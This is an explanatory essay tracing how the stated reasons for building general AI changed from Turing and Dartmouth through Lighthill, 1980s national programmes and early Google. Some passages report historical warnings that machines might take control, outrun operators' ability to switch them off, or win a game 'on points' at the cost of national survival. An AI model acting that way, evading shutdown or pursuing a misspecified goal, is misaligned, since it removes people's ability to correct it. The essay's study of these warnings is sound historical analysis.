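# How the stated reasons for building general AI have changed, from 1950 to 2026

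## Reasons, motives and the documents that record them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Researchers have tried to build machines with general intelligence since the mid-twentieth century, decades before anyone used the term AGI, and many have publicly given their reasons. From 1950 to the early 2010s, they mostly cited understanding the mind, building useful machines, national strength and scientific discovery. Since 2015, company founders and governments have added making AI safe by building it first, curing diseases, economic growth, competing with China and empowering individuals. In autumn 2026, some of them used the same reasons to argue for slowing down.

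### What the words mean

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997, and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Gubrud was writing about international security, and he described systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". METR, a group that tests AI models, quotes that line in its briefing *AGI*. The Google DeepMind paper quotes it without the words "industrial or military".

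The term "artificial general intelligence" spread for a different reason. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted it around 2000 because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and they wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a put-down of everyone else's research.

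Definitions of AGI still differ, mainly in what they measure. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes giving AI systems the test batteries that psychologists give to people, and a score of 100 percent would count as AGI. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed a ladder of performance levels in 2023. As described in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms all humans. Some definitions are financial, and METR lists $100 billion in profits and 10 percent annual growth in world output.

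The term "superintelligence" has a similar problem at its lower bound. A system slightly better than the best person in every field would reach the top of DeepMind's scale, but most people who use the word mean a much wider gap. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg describes a progression from "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, through "full AGI", which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, to superintelligence.

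These differences matter to anyone who makes promises about AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that existing systems already are AGI, because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held under the purely performance-based family and failed under three others, while the economic family could not settle it without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular systems are dated and another scorer might disagree. The sturdier point is that whoever sets the definition also determines when somebody can announce that AGI has arrived, and so influences company valuations and the start of regulation. Companies write many of the definitions themselves, and *Pathways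 to AGI* (2026) adds that each company's version is tied to the features of its own best model. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". That seems too strong for a goal that people pursued for decades with nothing to sell, but it is a fair warning about company announcements.

### Reason, motive and cause

A stated reason is a justification that someone gives publicly or in a document that later becomes public. It may differ from the speaker's private motive, and neither is the same as a cause, which is whatever made something possible or likely.

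One short passage shows how a stated reason, a motive and a cause can differ. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that some of the company's conduct looks weird, such as buying huge amounts of compute (processing power) while its revenue was relatively small. He explained it by "our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity" (Altman, 2026). Universal prosperity is the stated reason. The motive might be the same, or a wish to beat competitors, or some mixture. The essay cannot settle which, because a person with any of these motives could have published the same sentence. The cause must also include funders willing to provide money or credit, because a company with small revenue could not otherwise buy on that scale, however sincere its belief.

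It is usually impossible to tell from the evidence whether a stated reason was sincere. Stated reasons still attract staff, reassure legislators, and give critics a standard to hold the speaker to. Readers can also examine the assumptions in a stated reason without knowing the speaker's motives, by asking what risk it makes acceptable, who is supposed to benefit, and who is supposed to decide.

OpenAI's own texts are clearer about who should benefit from AGI than about who should make decisions about it or how much risk is acceptable. The 2018 charter was emphatic that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", to whom the company owed its "primary fiduciary duty". It said far less about who decides, and in practice it left the main judgements to OpenAI. In 2026 Altman wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should settle the key decisions, but he proposed no particular process.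 Neither text gives a figure for acceptable risk.

### Existential risk and the risk cutoff

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Builders of AI sometimes estimate its probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

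A number like that cannot tell anyone whether to build. For that one also needs a risk cutoff: the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given benefit would still make building worthwhile. The economist Charles Jones wrote the idea down formally. Let U₀ be the welfare people can expect without advanced AI, and U₁ their welfare if advanced AI arrives and goes well. With probability δ it goes badly and everyone dies, which counts as zero. Building is then worthwhile as long as (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, and the cutoff, in the notation of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, is

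δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) first measures welfare by remaining years of life, the simplest measure. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. From these figures he calculates a cutoff of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the same formula would give a cutoff of one third.

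In one set of calculations, Jones gets cutoffs from about 2 percent to about 95 percent, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, how much growth AI brings and whether it also lengthens lives. Amodei's estimate falls in the middle of that range, so the same forecast justifies going ahead on some assumptions and rules it out on others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), points out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may still reach different conclusions because they weigh uncertain harms and benefits differently.

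A cutoff also depends on assumptions about whose benefit counts and who decides. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and explicitly leaves future generations for another paper, although they would lose everything in an extinction. Jones has a "social planner" choose for everyone. No such planner exists, and Jones's model implies that real people would disagree, since the poor have more to gain than the rich from a gamble on much higher living standards.

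### Building at all, building now, building it oneself

The 97 percent figure compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It doesn't show whether waiting five years would be better, which Bostrom treats as a separate problem. He compares the situation to that of a heart patient considering risky surgery. The patient may have excellent reasons for the operation and still prefer to wait for a safer method, even though that means living with the disease in the meantime.

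Even two of the fiercest opponents of building superintelligence now may accept that there is a reason to build it at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date, but Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

The benefits of general AI don't by themselves give a particular person or company a reason to build it. A cure for Alzheimer's disease is worth the same to a patient whichever laboratory finds it, so the promise of cures doesn't explain why any particular person should found a company. That requires a claim about the other builders, for instance that they will go ahead anyway and be less careful, or that they belong to a hostile state.

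OpenAI's charter separates the company's mission from its reason for building AGI itself. OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI, so it did not need to be the builder. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's reason for building AGI anyway was that it had to work at the cutting edge to be effective, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later OpenAI essay, supports this by reporting that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Whether that is true depends on how safety research works and has little to do with the value of AGI to the world.

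Speakers often combine these arguments. A talk may begin with the hope of curing disease and end with a funding round, but a listener who accepts the argument about disease still needs a separate argument for the funding.

### What each kind of document can show

The evidence for stated reasons comes from documents with very different readers and very different penalties for being wrong.

| Document | Audience | Legal weight | What its author stands to gain |
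| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder's essay | The public, recruits, customers, politicians | Little by itself | Reputation, staff, goodwill |
| Company charter | Staff and the public; shareholders and courts if it is the certificate of incorporation | Slight for published principles, binding for a certificate | Trust, and room to pursue aims besides profit |
| US nonprofit's tax filing | The Internal Revenue Service and the public | Signed under penalty of perjury | Continued tax exemption |
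| Private email disclosed in court | Originally, only the recipient | Evidence in a lawsuit, rarely a commitment | Whatever the writer wanted from the recipient |
| Testimony to legislators | Legislators and the press | Knowingly false statements are a crime | Influence over laws and public spending |
| Share prospectus | Investors and the securities regulator | Liability for material misstatements and omissions | Capital, and some protection from lawsuits |

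A founder's essay usually gives the fullest version of a reason, because the founder chooses the subject and the length. That freedom also makes the essay a poor source for anything inconvenient to the founder.

"Charter" can refer to two kinds of document. OpenAI's is a statement of principles on its website, and publishing the phrase "fiduciary duty" there does not by itself create one. Anthropic's is a certificate of incorporation, filed with the state of Delaware, that includes a purpose clause. Willison (2026), a software developer who compares such documents, found that in 2021 the stated purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". By October 2026 the closing words had become "the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. The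 clause has force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. But Delaware allows only shareholders with a minimum stake to sue over that balance, so the public cannot enforce the clause even though it names humanity as the beneficiary. Both versions commit the company to developing advanced AI responsibly but give no reason for developing it at all.

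A US nonprofit describes its mission in a tax filing every year, so a reader can date a change of wording to within about a year, as with OpenAI's filings. The entries are short and unexplained, so they are good evidence of when a stated reason changed but poor evidence of why. Public benefit corporations don't have to file such a description every year, as Willison points out, and no comparable series exists for Anthropic.

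Private emails, such as the OpenAI founders' correspondence made public through litigation, come closest to showing motive because their writers did not expect the public to read them. But the writers were still trying to persuade someone, often a co-founder or a funder, and the parties to a lawsuit choose which messages to show the judge.

Testimony shows how people present their reasons when they want something from the government, or want it to hold off. In April 2018, the month OpenAI published its charter, Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, gave a written statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Clark introduced OpenAI as a non-profit whose goal was to ensure that "powerful artificial intelligence benefits all of humanity". The charter uses the same sentence, but with "artificial general intelligence" instead of "powerful artificial intelligence".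 The difference may be accidental, though the vaguer phrase was surely easier to understand for legislators who had never heard of AGI.

Unlike the other documents, a prospectus gives its author a legal incentive to list what could go wrong, because investors can sue over a hazard that the company knew about and left out. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, therefore warned that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools, as reported by Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters. But the incentive has limits. A shareholder group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that SpaceX had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The SEC also does not vouch for a prospectus's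 accuracy, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of its own. The law restricts publicity too. Anthropic announced its confidential draft under Rule 135, which permits little more than a notice that an offering is planned.

Readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagreed about how frank it was. Nolan was struck that a company selling shares would warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found existential risk mentioned only briefly, by a company trying to sound as normal as possible. They can both be right, because Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses, and by that standard it is highly unusual, while Mowshowitz was already familiar with Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s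 risks to investors*, gives the explanation that best fits the genre, which is that a prospectus describes risks to the people buying shares and gives little space to everyone else.

But few sources are better than a prospectus for showing who makes a company's decisions. Anthropic had to disclose in its prospectus that a trust of financially disinterested trustees would generally elect a majority of its board, and that a company owned by its seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally.

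## 1950 to 1993: understanding the mind, useful machines and national strength

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, said almost nothing in his best-known paper about why anyone should want machines to think. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is mostly about whether they could. Turing replaced that question with a game in which an interrogator types questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. He estimated that writing the program by hand might take sixty people fifty years, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. The closest he came to stating a purpose was a hope that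 machines "will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he didn't explain what people would gain from this.

The omission makes sense if Turing was mainly trying to persuade sceptical colleagues that such a machine was possible. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, thought this was his aim and called the paper "propaganda". Jack Copeland repeats the remark in his introduction to a reprint of the paper.

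Turing included fear among nine objections to thinking machines. Under the heading "Heads in the Sand", he described people who hope that machines cannot think because they find the consequences too dreadful. He thought these people needed consolation more than refutation. His response is logically fair, because dread is not evidence that something is impossible, but it leaves open whether anyone should build a thinking machine if it is possible.

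Turing gave a reason for trying to build a thinking machine at the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. Thinking was still rather mysterious, he said, and the attempt would help people find out how they think. For this purpose, the machine need not be useful or cleverer than a person. It need not even work, since a failed model of the mind can show that a theory was wrong.

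Earlier in the same talk, he had warned that a machine that could think might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept it subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected the species to feel greatly humbled. If this danger came at all, he thought it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which he called remote but not astronomically remote. He was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme at about the same time. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes his view that once machine thinking had begun, machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In the May broadcast, Turing stated both the reason for building such machines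 and the danger, but he did not weigh one against the other, and he mentioned no safeguard except turning off the power.

### Dartmouth and the simulation of thought

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions no dangers. They proposed a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They promised a significant advance on at least one problem from a list that included language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. On self-improvement, they wrote only that a truly intelligent machine would probably do it and that some schemes for it deserved study.

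The proposal contains no promise of benefits either, which is odd for a grant application. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, had taken the idea to the Rockefeller Foundation, where he and Claude Shannon met Robert Morison, the director of biological and medical research. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, Morison was unsure whether the foundation would pay for something so visionary. Even so, the four proposers didn't offer him any cures or products. They seem to have assumed that a scientific problem of this size needed no further justification, which was perhaps true for a summer seminar.

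Allen Newell, of the RAND Corporation, and Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, turned Turing's reason into a working method. They arrived partway through the summer with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. *The Summer AI Named Itself*, an online history by kube-dojo, calls it the meeting's only substantial running demonstration. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, was itself a psychological theory that they could test by running it. They asked volunteers to think aloud while solving logic problems, then compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. Where the two matched, they had evidence that people solved the problem in that way.

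Simon's second reason came from his work on how managers make decisions. Businesses faced many problems that were too messy for the mathematics of the time, and he expected programs that used rules of thumb to help with them. In a lecture that he and Newell published in 1958, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took about forty years to come true. Simon also acknowledged, as the Dartmouth proposal did not, that machines more intelligent than people would force people to reconsider their place in the world. He hoped that people would come to understand their own minds first.

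### Good's argument for building it early

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a far stronger reason than curiosity. The first sentence of his most famous paper is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, went on to an argument that later writers have repeated many times:

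1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.
4. Human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

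The argument depends mostly on its third step. If a machine designs better than any person, it can presumably design something better than people could. But that doesn't mean each new machine can improve on itself by as large a margin, or quickly, since design may depend on slow experiments or scarce materials. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, although the possibility is serious enough that companies now plan around it, calling it recursive self-improvement.

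Good also addressed the objection that building such a machine would not be worth the cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no sense in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed about machines of ordinary intelligence, but he guessed, without offering a calculation, that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost, and that this would change the economics. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

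James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reads Good's claim about survival as a response to the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, problems so complex that only better thinking could solve them. Barrat also suggests that the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy were on Good's mind. The dates only partly support this. Good based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft that April, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Kennedy was killed in November 1963. Good had already described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that machines designing better machines could lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race.

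Good's opening sentence, if true, raises the risk a person should accept. By Jones's formula, the risk cutoff rises as life without the machine gets worse. If people will not survive without it, the cutoff is close to 100 percent, and almost any gamble looks reasonable. The word "early" adds a claim about timing, because a machine that arrived after the catastrophe would be no use. This reasoning depends on whether humanity really was doomed without the machine, which Good asserts in that sentence without arguing for it.

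He later withdrew this reason. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that "survival" should probably be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over. His original reason had not involved competition between countries.

### Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His warnings began with the effects of automation on workers. In a 1949 article, which Markoff later described in the New York Times but which went unpublished at the time, he warned that combining automatic machines with the low value the factory system put on people would bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book from 1950, he expected demand for purely repetitive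 factory labour to end abruptly. His concern was who would benefit, since the machines could work exactly as their owners intended and still ruin the people they replaced.

According to *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy had wanted to keep his new field away from Wiener so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

By the end of the decade Wiener was also worried about machines that did not do what their owners intended. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started from a draughts-playing program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. One of his two conclusions was that a machine may act much faster than people can follow, so that they understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. This is a problem for Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments, because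 the operators "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The second was about purpose. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his military example, generals would have to train a learning machine on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

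Good and Wiener agreed on much. In 1959 Good had written that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. But they disagreed about docility. Good's conclusion depends on an ultraintelligent machine that will explain how to control it. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose masters want them to be both clever and obedient, and answered that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". If Wiener was right, the fifth step of Good's argument fails once the machine is intelligent enough to be worth having. Wiener's comparison is only an analogy, and a machine's builders may be able to choose its aims in a way that no slaveholder could. But Good had no argument that they could, and his version relies on people asking the machine itself how to control it.

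Wiener accepted the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, and he did not call for research to stop. But he rejected the assumption that "the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better.

### What military money required

Computers were expensive, and curiosity about the mind was unlikely to justify the expense on its own. In the United States, the Department of Defense paid for much of the field's early growth, at first through the Air Force and the Navy and from 1962 mainly through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Good was employed at the time by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that worked for the Pentagon, and he thanked a typist there in his paper on human survival, so that paper also had some defence money behind it.

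J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who set up ARPA's computing office, wanted computers that would help people think and help military commanders direct their forces. His office and its successors gave large grants with few conditions to a few laboratories, chiefly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie. A researcher could therefore write in a journal about vision or reasoning while an official told Congress about command and control, and neither had to adopt the other's reasons. Only some projects had an obvious military use from the start. For example, defence and intelligence agencies paid for work on machine translation from Russian because they had too few people to read all their Soviet documents.

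In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress made that arrangement harder to maintain. An amendment named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mansfield wanted civilian agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to pay for more basic research. A year later Congress loosened the rule to allow research that, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, had a potential relationship to a military function.

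The strict wording therefore governed only one year's budget, and its effect on AI is hard to separate from other pressures. ARPA's budgets were tight in the early 1970s, and George Heilmeier, who became its director in 1975, independently pressed AI researchers for practical results. But the amendment clearly made the military reason compulsory. A laboratory that had asked for money to study vision now had a strong incentive to mention reconnaissance photographs, whether or not it planned to change its research, so American defence proposals from the 1970s are poor evidence of what the researchers wanted.

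### Lighthill on why people build robots

In Britain, the argument over the reasons for AI research was public. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, so its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill was an outsider to AI, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. After two months of reading and correspondence, he sorted AI research into three categories based explicitly on its long-term motivations in the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

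| Category | The work | The motive, as Lighthill saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, Advanced Automation | Speech and character recognition, translation, theorem proving, product assembly | To replace people with machines for specific industrial, military or scientific purposes |
| B, Building Robots | Machines that combine eye and hand, play games, solve everyday problems or use language | To be a "bridge" that feeds ideas to A and C |
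| C, Computer-based study of the central nervous system | Models of memory, vision, language and learning | To understand brains and minds |

Lighthill accepted the motives for categories A and C as clear and respectable. He thought category B had no convincing purpose of its own, and without it he saw AI as two separate fields, a branch of engineering and a branch of biology.

He then speculated about what really attracted people to robots. He suggested the old fascination with artificial people, from the medieval homunculus to *Frankenstein*, and asked how far scientists were obliged to cater to the public's taste for robots. He also cited the argument that men do laborious creative work to compensate for being unable to give birth, and wrote that if this were true, building robots might be the ideal compensation. As evidence, he noted that most robots operated in a child's world, where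 they played games, stacked bricks and recognised pictures. He called the relationship between robot and builder "pseudo-maternal".

Lighthill hedged this heavily and admitted that it might be quite wrong. The reasoning is weak anyway, and his own report contains a better explanation for why researchers chose toy worlds. A few paragraphs later, he noted that limited computer power had confined robots to chessboards and table-tops of coloured blocks.

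His evidence on results was much better. Speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, and enormous sums spent on translation had produced very little of use. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows so fast that a general method soon runs out of time, however fast the computer is. Programs succeeded only when programmers built in detailed human knowledge of one subject. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. The need for such specialized knowledge undermined the main attraction of category A, which was the prospect of a method that would work everywhere.

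Lighthill also quoted from letters that "able and respected scientists" had sent him in 1972. Some called AI another step in evolution, or thought an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and some expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. So some researchers at the time did hold the largest hopes for general AI, though these hopes appeared more often in letters than in grant applications. He thought it wise to compare them with earlier predictions, nearly all of which had failed.

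### The replies, and who kept their funding

The council printed the report with replies, which split along Lighthill's categories. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, defended its work and asked for more money for computers. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had moved into brain research, had always seen AI as a tool for understanding the brain, not a subject in its own right. In his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for that work.

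McCarthy made the most important objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that the three categories had no place for what most AI researchers thought they were studying, which was intelligence in general. This meant the structure of information and of problem-solving, whether in a brain or a machine, and whether or not anyone had a use for it. The objection exposes a real flaw, because Lighthill had defined category B by what it contributed to A and C, so by definition it could have no value of its own. The objection doesn't excuse the poor results, but poor results don't show that a young science lacks a subject.

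The council's stated reason is open to question too. It said it wanted an unbiased view, but Bushell points out that the two main British centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were pressing for expensive American computers and that the council worried about the cost. Bushell also notes that the historian Jon Agar has shown the council gave Lighthill quite strong guidance about what it expected him to find.

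Funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, according to Bushell. An overview accompanying the online copy of Lighthill's report describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, though some research continued. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected scientists to abandon category B within 25 years. Researchers whose stated aim was a general machine lost the most, while Lighthill still approved of those who wanted to automate a particular task or understand the brain.

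### Rivalry between states in the 1980s

General AI regained public support when governments began to fear one another's programmes. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would draw inferences from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Its planners wanted Japan to lead in computing after decades of catching up with American companies. They also justified the project as a way to raise productivity in offices and services, save energy, cope with an ageing population and contribute to international research.

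Foreign readers mostly noticed the first reason. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a writer on AI, argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth and that the country with the best machines for processing it would gain enormous economic power. They said Japan had a plan to become that country and the United States had none, so the United States needed its own national effort. Feigenbaum had led the work on DENDRAL, and their confidence rested on the lesson that programs work when people fill them with expert knowledge, which Lighthill had counted as a setback. Feigenbaum had also co-founded companies that sold such systems, so he stood to gain if governments accepted the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

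A race argument like this needs fewer premises than the earlier reasons. Someone making it has to show only that it would be worse if a rival had the machines first, not that the machines will cure anyone or explain the mind. In this argument the danger is falling behind, and Wiener's worries about speed and purpose have no obvious place.

Three governments spent heavily:

| Programme | Approximate cost | Promised uses | Outcome |
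| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982 to 1992 | $400 million from the government | Machines that reason, translate and understand speech | Working parallel computers and logic-programming software, but few commercial users |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US, 1983 to 1993 | $1 billion | A self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, battle management for the navy | Prototypes and advances in parallel computing, but no general machine intelligence |
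| Alvey Programme, UK, 1983 to 1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | Better chips, software, interfaces and knowledge-based systems for British industry | Closer links between universities and companies, but no lasting lead over foreign competitors |

The American programme shows how a race argument can win support for a project that its backers already want for other reasons. DARPA's managers had their own plans for advanced computing before the Japanese challenge became a political issue. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, then used that challenge to win support in Congress, and the three military applications gave each armed service a reason to support the programme. The rivalry DARPA invoked with Japan, a US ally, was economic, but the applications were for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

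DARPA's 1983 plan also gave the speed of modern battle as a reason to hand more decisions to machines. In defence against nuclear missiles, for example, it said commanders would probably have to rely on them almost completely. Wiener had seen this speed as a danger, because machines might act faster than their operators could understand. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of American computer scientists, objected that nobody could test such software under realistic conditions and that it might fail in a crisis. Wiener had made much the same point about war games in 1960.

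Britain's programme was named after John Alvey of British Telecom, who chaired the committee that designed it after British officials and scientists returned from Tokyo. It included research on "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which the overview published with Lighthill's report traces to a council meeting in September 1982. This research was Britain's first attempt at a major AI effort since Lighthill, and its name avoided the words "artificial intelligence". The science had improved somewhat in the decade since, mainly through expert systems. But the threat from abroad was new, and it is hard to believe that ministers would have found £200 million without it.

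Japan never gained the expected lead. Its project built much of what its engineers had specified, but ordinary workstations improved faster than its specialised machines, which few customers wanted. Other governments had responded to Japan's published plan years before anyone could judge its results. The United States and China face the same difficulty in their race today, though the capabilities of both countries' systems are now far easier to observe. By 1993 DARPA had moved on to high-performance computing, which officials justified by its use in weather forecasting and scientific simulation, neither of which required a machine that could think.

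## 1998 to 2014: better search, scientific discovery and hopes for superintelligence

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, two graduate students at Stanford, founded Google in 1998. The company took an interest in machines that could think as governments were losing interest in them. In a 2000 interview published in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, Page answered a question about where he saw himself in ten or twenty years by saying, "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google."

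### The ultimate search engine

Google's first engine, built by Page and Brin, ranked pages by the links between them. Older engines counted how often a word appeared on a page, so a search for "Stanford" brought up random pages that mentioned the university. In Google's system, each page divided its score among the pages it linked to, so a page ranked highly when other high-ranking pages linked to it. This measured a page's reputation without the computer having to understand what the page meant or what the searcher wanted to find out.

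Page's ultimate search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. He thought it could then answer any question, because almost everything was on the web. In Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), a Google speaker at Stanford went further, reasoning that a machine able to answer any question could do "basically anything". Both claims are too hasty. The web holds what people have already found out and written down, so an engine that understood all of it might still not know how to cure a disease that nobody has cured, because finding a cure also takes research.

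Page admitted that Google was "nowhere near" such a machine, but said it could get closer in small steps, each of which would improve the product. In Good's argument for an ultraintelligent machine, the reward came only at the end, whereas Google could earn money before the machine was built. Page also said the work was tremendously interesting intellectually, a reason Turing would have recognised.

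In July 2002, *The mind of God* (Willison, 2002) quoted Brin telling the magazine Red Herring that a perfect search engine "would be the mind of God". In *Google* (Michels), a television report from about the same time, Brin said the company was striving for something like HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though he hoped to avoid the "bug" that made HAL kill the crew. In 2004 he told Newsweek that people would be better off with all the world's information attached directly to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own.

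According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. That is hard to reconcile with the interview from 2000, in which he recalled collecting links for a dissertation without knowing what he would do with them. His ambition to build AI probably grew with the company, although his father had been a professor of the subject.

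Because the founders justified AI as a way to improve search, people mostly discussed the harms of search engines. Critics told Michels that ranking by links favoured established sites over new ones, and that Google's records of people's searches threatened their privacy. Brin answered that a privacy policy barred the company from selling the data. Page and Brin had warned in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would tend to favour advertisers over users. Google began selling advertisements beside its results in 2000.

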